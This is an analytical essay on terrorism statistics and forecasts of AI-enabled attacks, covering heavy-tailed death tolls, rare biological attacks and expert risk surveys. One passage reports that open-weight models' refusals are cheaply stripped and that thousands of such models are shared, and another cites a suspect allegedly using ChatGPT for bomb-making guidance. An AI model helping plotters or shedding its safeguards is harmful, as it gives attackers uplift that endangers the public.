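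Counts that exclude crime for profit may also miss one of the sharpest rises in the use of a new weapon. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites figures showing that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and to 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartels are not small groups, but their use of drones shows how quickly a useful weapon can spread.

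Counts of attacks also miss most of the plots that police stop early. The Institute for Economics & Peace estimates that between 2022 and 2025 security services foiled 68% of plots by adults and 97% of plots involving a minor. At those rates, there is one completed attack for about every three adult plots, but only one for about every 33 plots involving minors. Children and adolescents now account for 42% of terrorism investigations in Europe and North America, three times their share in 2021, and a count of deaths would show hardly any of that increase.

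Lone attackers were three times as likely as groups of two or more to carry out their plans. This is most likely because they have no accomplices who might talk to the police, not because they have better weapons. A rise in the share of attackers who act alone might therefore mean that police have become better at catching groups.

START counts only attacks reported by at least one reliable, independent source, so it probably undercounts them in places such as Syria and Yemen. Its data also lack almost all the details for 1993 because the index cards were lost.

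The counts also depend on definitions. START's *June News* reports 491 deaths in the United States from 2023 through 2025, or about 164 a year, but those figures come from a newer database that includes targeted violence that is not terrorism. The institute counts 28 American deaths from terrorism in 2025, its highest figure since 2019.

### Why the largest attacks are hard to predict

The deadliest attack of 2023 killed over 1,100 people, the deadliest of 2024 killed 237, and the deadliest of 2025 killed 120. Deaths per attack have a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that extreme values are rare but far more common than a bell curve would allow. Human heights are not heavy-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

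The computer scientist Aaron Clauset and his colleagues showed in 2007 that the death tolls of terrorist attacks follow such a distribution. Among attacks that kill at least ten or so people, an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare. In 2013 Clauset and Ryan Woodard used this pattern to estimate the chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11 between 1968 and 2007. They put it at 11–35%, depending on the shape they assumed for the tail.

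An example shows why the shape of the distribution matters so much. Suppose 1,000 attacks each kill at least ten people, with an expected 35 deaths per attack. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, attacks become 25 times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, whereas if it is thin-tailed, their number halves with every 17 extra deaths.

| Deaths in one attack | Expected number, heavy tail | Expected number, thin tail |
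|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 40 | 27 |
| At least 1,000 | 1.6 | practically zero |
| At least 3,000 | 0.34 | practically zero |

The two versions have the same average and produce similar numbers of attacks with 100 deaths, so they would be hard to tell apart from a short record. Yet a short record from the heavy-tailed version has a 29% chance of including at least one attack as large as that of September 2001, while one from the thin-tailed version has almost no chance. Attacks that large would account for about a tenth of all expected deaths in the heavy-tailed version, so the 71% of its records without one would usually have averages that are too low.

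This is why the low average of recent years, about two deaths per attack, is weak evidence about how deadly an attack could be. It does not mean that the deadliest attacks are becoming more likely. The calculation assumes that future attackers will resemble past ones, but airlines have strengthened their cockpit doors, and a contagious pathogen could kill far more people than any recorded attack. A high death toll also does not imply that the group responsible was small. Hamas sent thousands of fighters into Israel in the deadliest attack of 2023.

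### Chemical and biological attacks

Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone's *Bioterrorism* (2022) reports 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019, based on the Global Terrorism Database. The attacks killed nine people and injured 806. The anthrax letters of 2001 caused five of the deaths. Most of the injured fell ill in Oregon in 1984, after members of the Rajneesh sect put salmonella in restaurant salad bars.

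Roughly one in 6,000 attacks in the database is biological. Chemical attacks are more common but still number only a few hundred, and many involved tear gas, corrosive liquids or industrial chemicals rather than nerve agents. In some of the deadlier ones, such as al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine bombings, the explosion caused many of the deaths.

The number of attempts is probably higher. Authorities did not notice Aum's failed biological attacks in 1990, for example, and a count based on news reports can include such failures only if someone later confesses. Counting them would make biological weapons look more popular with terrorists, but even less effective.

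Nine deaths in 50 years is a reassuring record, but 33 attacks are too few to rule out a serious risk of an epidemic. If each attack had carried a 9% chance of starting one, there would still have been about a 4% chance that none of them did. Most of the attacks did not test that risk, because they used anthrax, which does not normally pass from one person to another. The record shows that such attacks have been rare and mostly ineffective, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if someone released a contagious virus.

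### What analysts expect from AI

In the CSIS brief, the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian expect AI to strengthen terrorism gradually, with the largest effects in propaganda, recruitment and fraud. Terrorists usually adopt technology that others have already proved, because a failed experiment wastes money and may lead to arrest. They therefore predict "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" rather than a large increase in sophisticated attacks. They also expect AI to help governments find suspects, at some risk to civil liberties.

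The brief makes an exception for people who want to destroy society rather than change it. Most terrorist groups have supporters whom an epidemic might kill, but nihilists and doomsday cults lack that reason to hold back. They belong to Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". Broekaert and Clarke are similarly sober about the Islamic State's use of AI, but they also warn counterterrorism agencies not to overlook rare extreme events or open-source models.

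The evidence for gradual change comes partly from history and partly from recent plots. In one case that CSIS cites, Indian investigators reportedly allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket bomb. Because the suspect allegedly used both, it is hard to tell how much ChatGPT helped.

Several American attackers also used AI in 2025, including those responsible for the New Orleans truck attack and the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs. Kempkey and colleagues found limited evidence that it made their attacks more effective. Outsiders rarely see a plotter's full conversations with AI and cannot know how the attack would have gone without them, so AI may still have made a difference, although driving a truck into a crowd does not require its help.

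Kempkey and colleagues point out that a chatbot offers adaptable advice without revealing the plot to another person. A bomb-making manual cannot answer questions, and a human mentor might be an informer. With a chatbot, a lone attacker could get some of the benefits of belonging to a group without the usual risk of betrayal, although the company that runs the chatbot may be monitoring the conversation.

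In October 2026, the Belfer Center at Harvard used a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which people imagine that a disaster has happened and work out how it came about. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, pre-mortem co-author Stephen Casper predicts that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly protected model that a company runs itself. Companies have good tools for filtering requests and watching users, but not all companies use them fully. Removing an open-weight model's refusals costs a few thousand dollars at most. On one sharing site, Casper counts some 15,000 models whose safeguards users have already removed.

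Casper thinks there is a credible risk of such an attack within months or a year or two, if not already. Casper gives no probability in the interview, and most of the evidence there is about what models can do rather than what terrorists have done. Casper is more confident about hacking than about biological and chemical weapons, where there is less open research.

An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should take attacks with conventional weapons about as seriously as chemical and biological ones. The record of attacks supports this, since most terrorists use guns and bombs. The article also warns that one major AI-enabled attack could lead to heavy-handed regulation, including export controls and limits on distributing models. Rules adopted after such an attack might restrict dangerous models, but export controls aimed at rivals would do little to help governments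 cooperate.

### Comparing the forecasts

The highest estimate comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks between 2025 and 2030 at 21%, or 12% if governments and companies took practical precautions.

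This doesn't necessarily contradict CSIS, which measured something different. Saeri and colleagues' category includes attacks by states and the use of autonomous weapons in war. They also count a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, even if nobody dies.

| Source | What it assesses | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | How AI may change terrorism in the coming years | Gradual gains, mostly for less skilled attackers |
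| Harvard Gazette | A terrorist attack with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Probably a poorly protected or open-weight model; no probability given |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society, by 2030 | 21%, or 12% with precautions |
| Kempkey and colleagues | Whether smaller wars and AI increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism | Probably yes, by an unknown amount |

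The Tokyo subway attack killed about 13 people, but it would probably meet the Belfer Center's threshold, which also counts serious injuries. Saeri and colleagues' threshold is 20,000 times the Belfer Center's for deaths but only 100 times for money. Much of the 21% may therefore reflect fear of expensive cyberattacks rather than of mass killing.

The biosecurity forecasts described earlier support this. The median expert's higher estimate was a 1.5% chance per year of an epidemic that kills over 100,000 people. Spread evenly over five years, 21% is about 4.6% per year, which is three times as high even though it is for a much larger death toll. The 21% estimate came from different experts, who may have been more pessimistic, but cyberattacks, wars and financial losses probably explain part of the gap.

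Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies. Participants estimated probabilities only for risks in their own fields, so the 21% comes from only some of the 272 experts. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk.

Kempkey and colleagues divide expected harm into the rate of attempts, the share that succeed and the severity of each success, instead of giving a single number. They then judge how three developments might affect each part as AI improves.

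| Development | More attempts | More successes | Greater severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters bring skills out of war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps to plan attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups to coordinate | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

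These ratings describe how likely each part is to rise, not how far. "Likely" would fit if AI raised both the number of attempts and their success rate by 1%, which would increase expected harm by about 2%, or by 50%, which would more than double it. For the near future, Kempkey and colleagues rate greater severity from AI-assisted planning as unlikely, which is close to what CSIS expects. They are most confident about skills that fighters learn in war, which people have so far passed on without AI.

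### Do fewer people now cause more harm?

None of these sources shows that small groups now do more harm per attacker. To test this, researchers would have to record how many people took part in each attack and what it cost them. START and the Institute for Economics & Peace publish deaths per attack instead. By START's count, these fell from about 2.6 in 2014 to 2.4 in 2019, and the institute reports a fall from 2.1 to 1.8 between 2024 and 2025.

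The large share of lone attackers in the West is not enough evidence either, since most anarchist bombers before 1914 also worked alone or with a few friends. Stronger evidence would be lone attackers succeeding more often, or killing more people, with methods that used to require a team. The Mexican breach comes closest to this, but it was a data theft, which no count of terrorism includes. In Australia's deadliest terrorist attack, at Bondi Beach in December 2025, two extremists shot 15 people dead.
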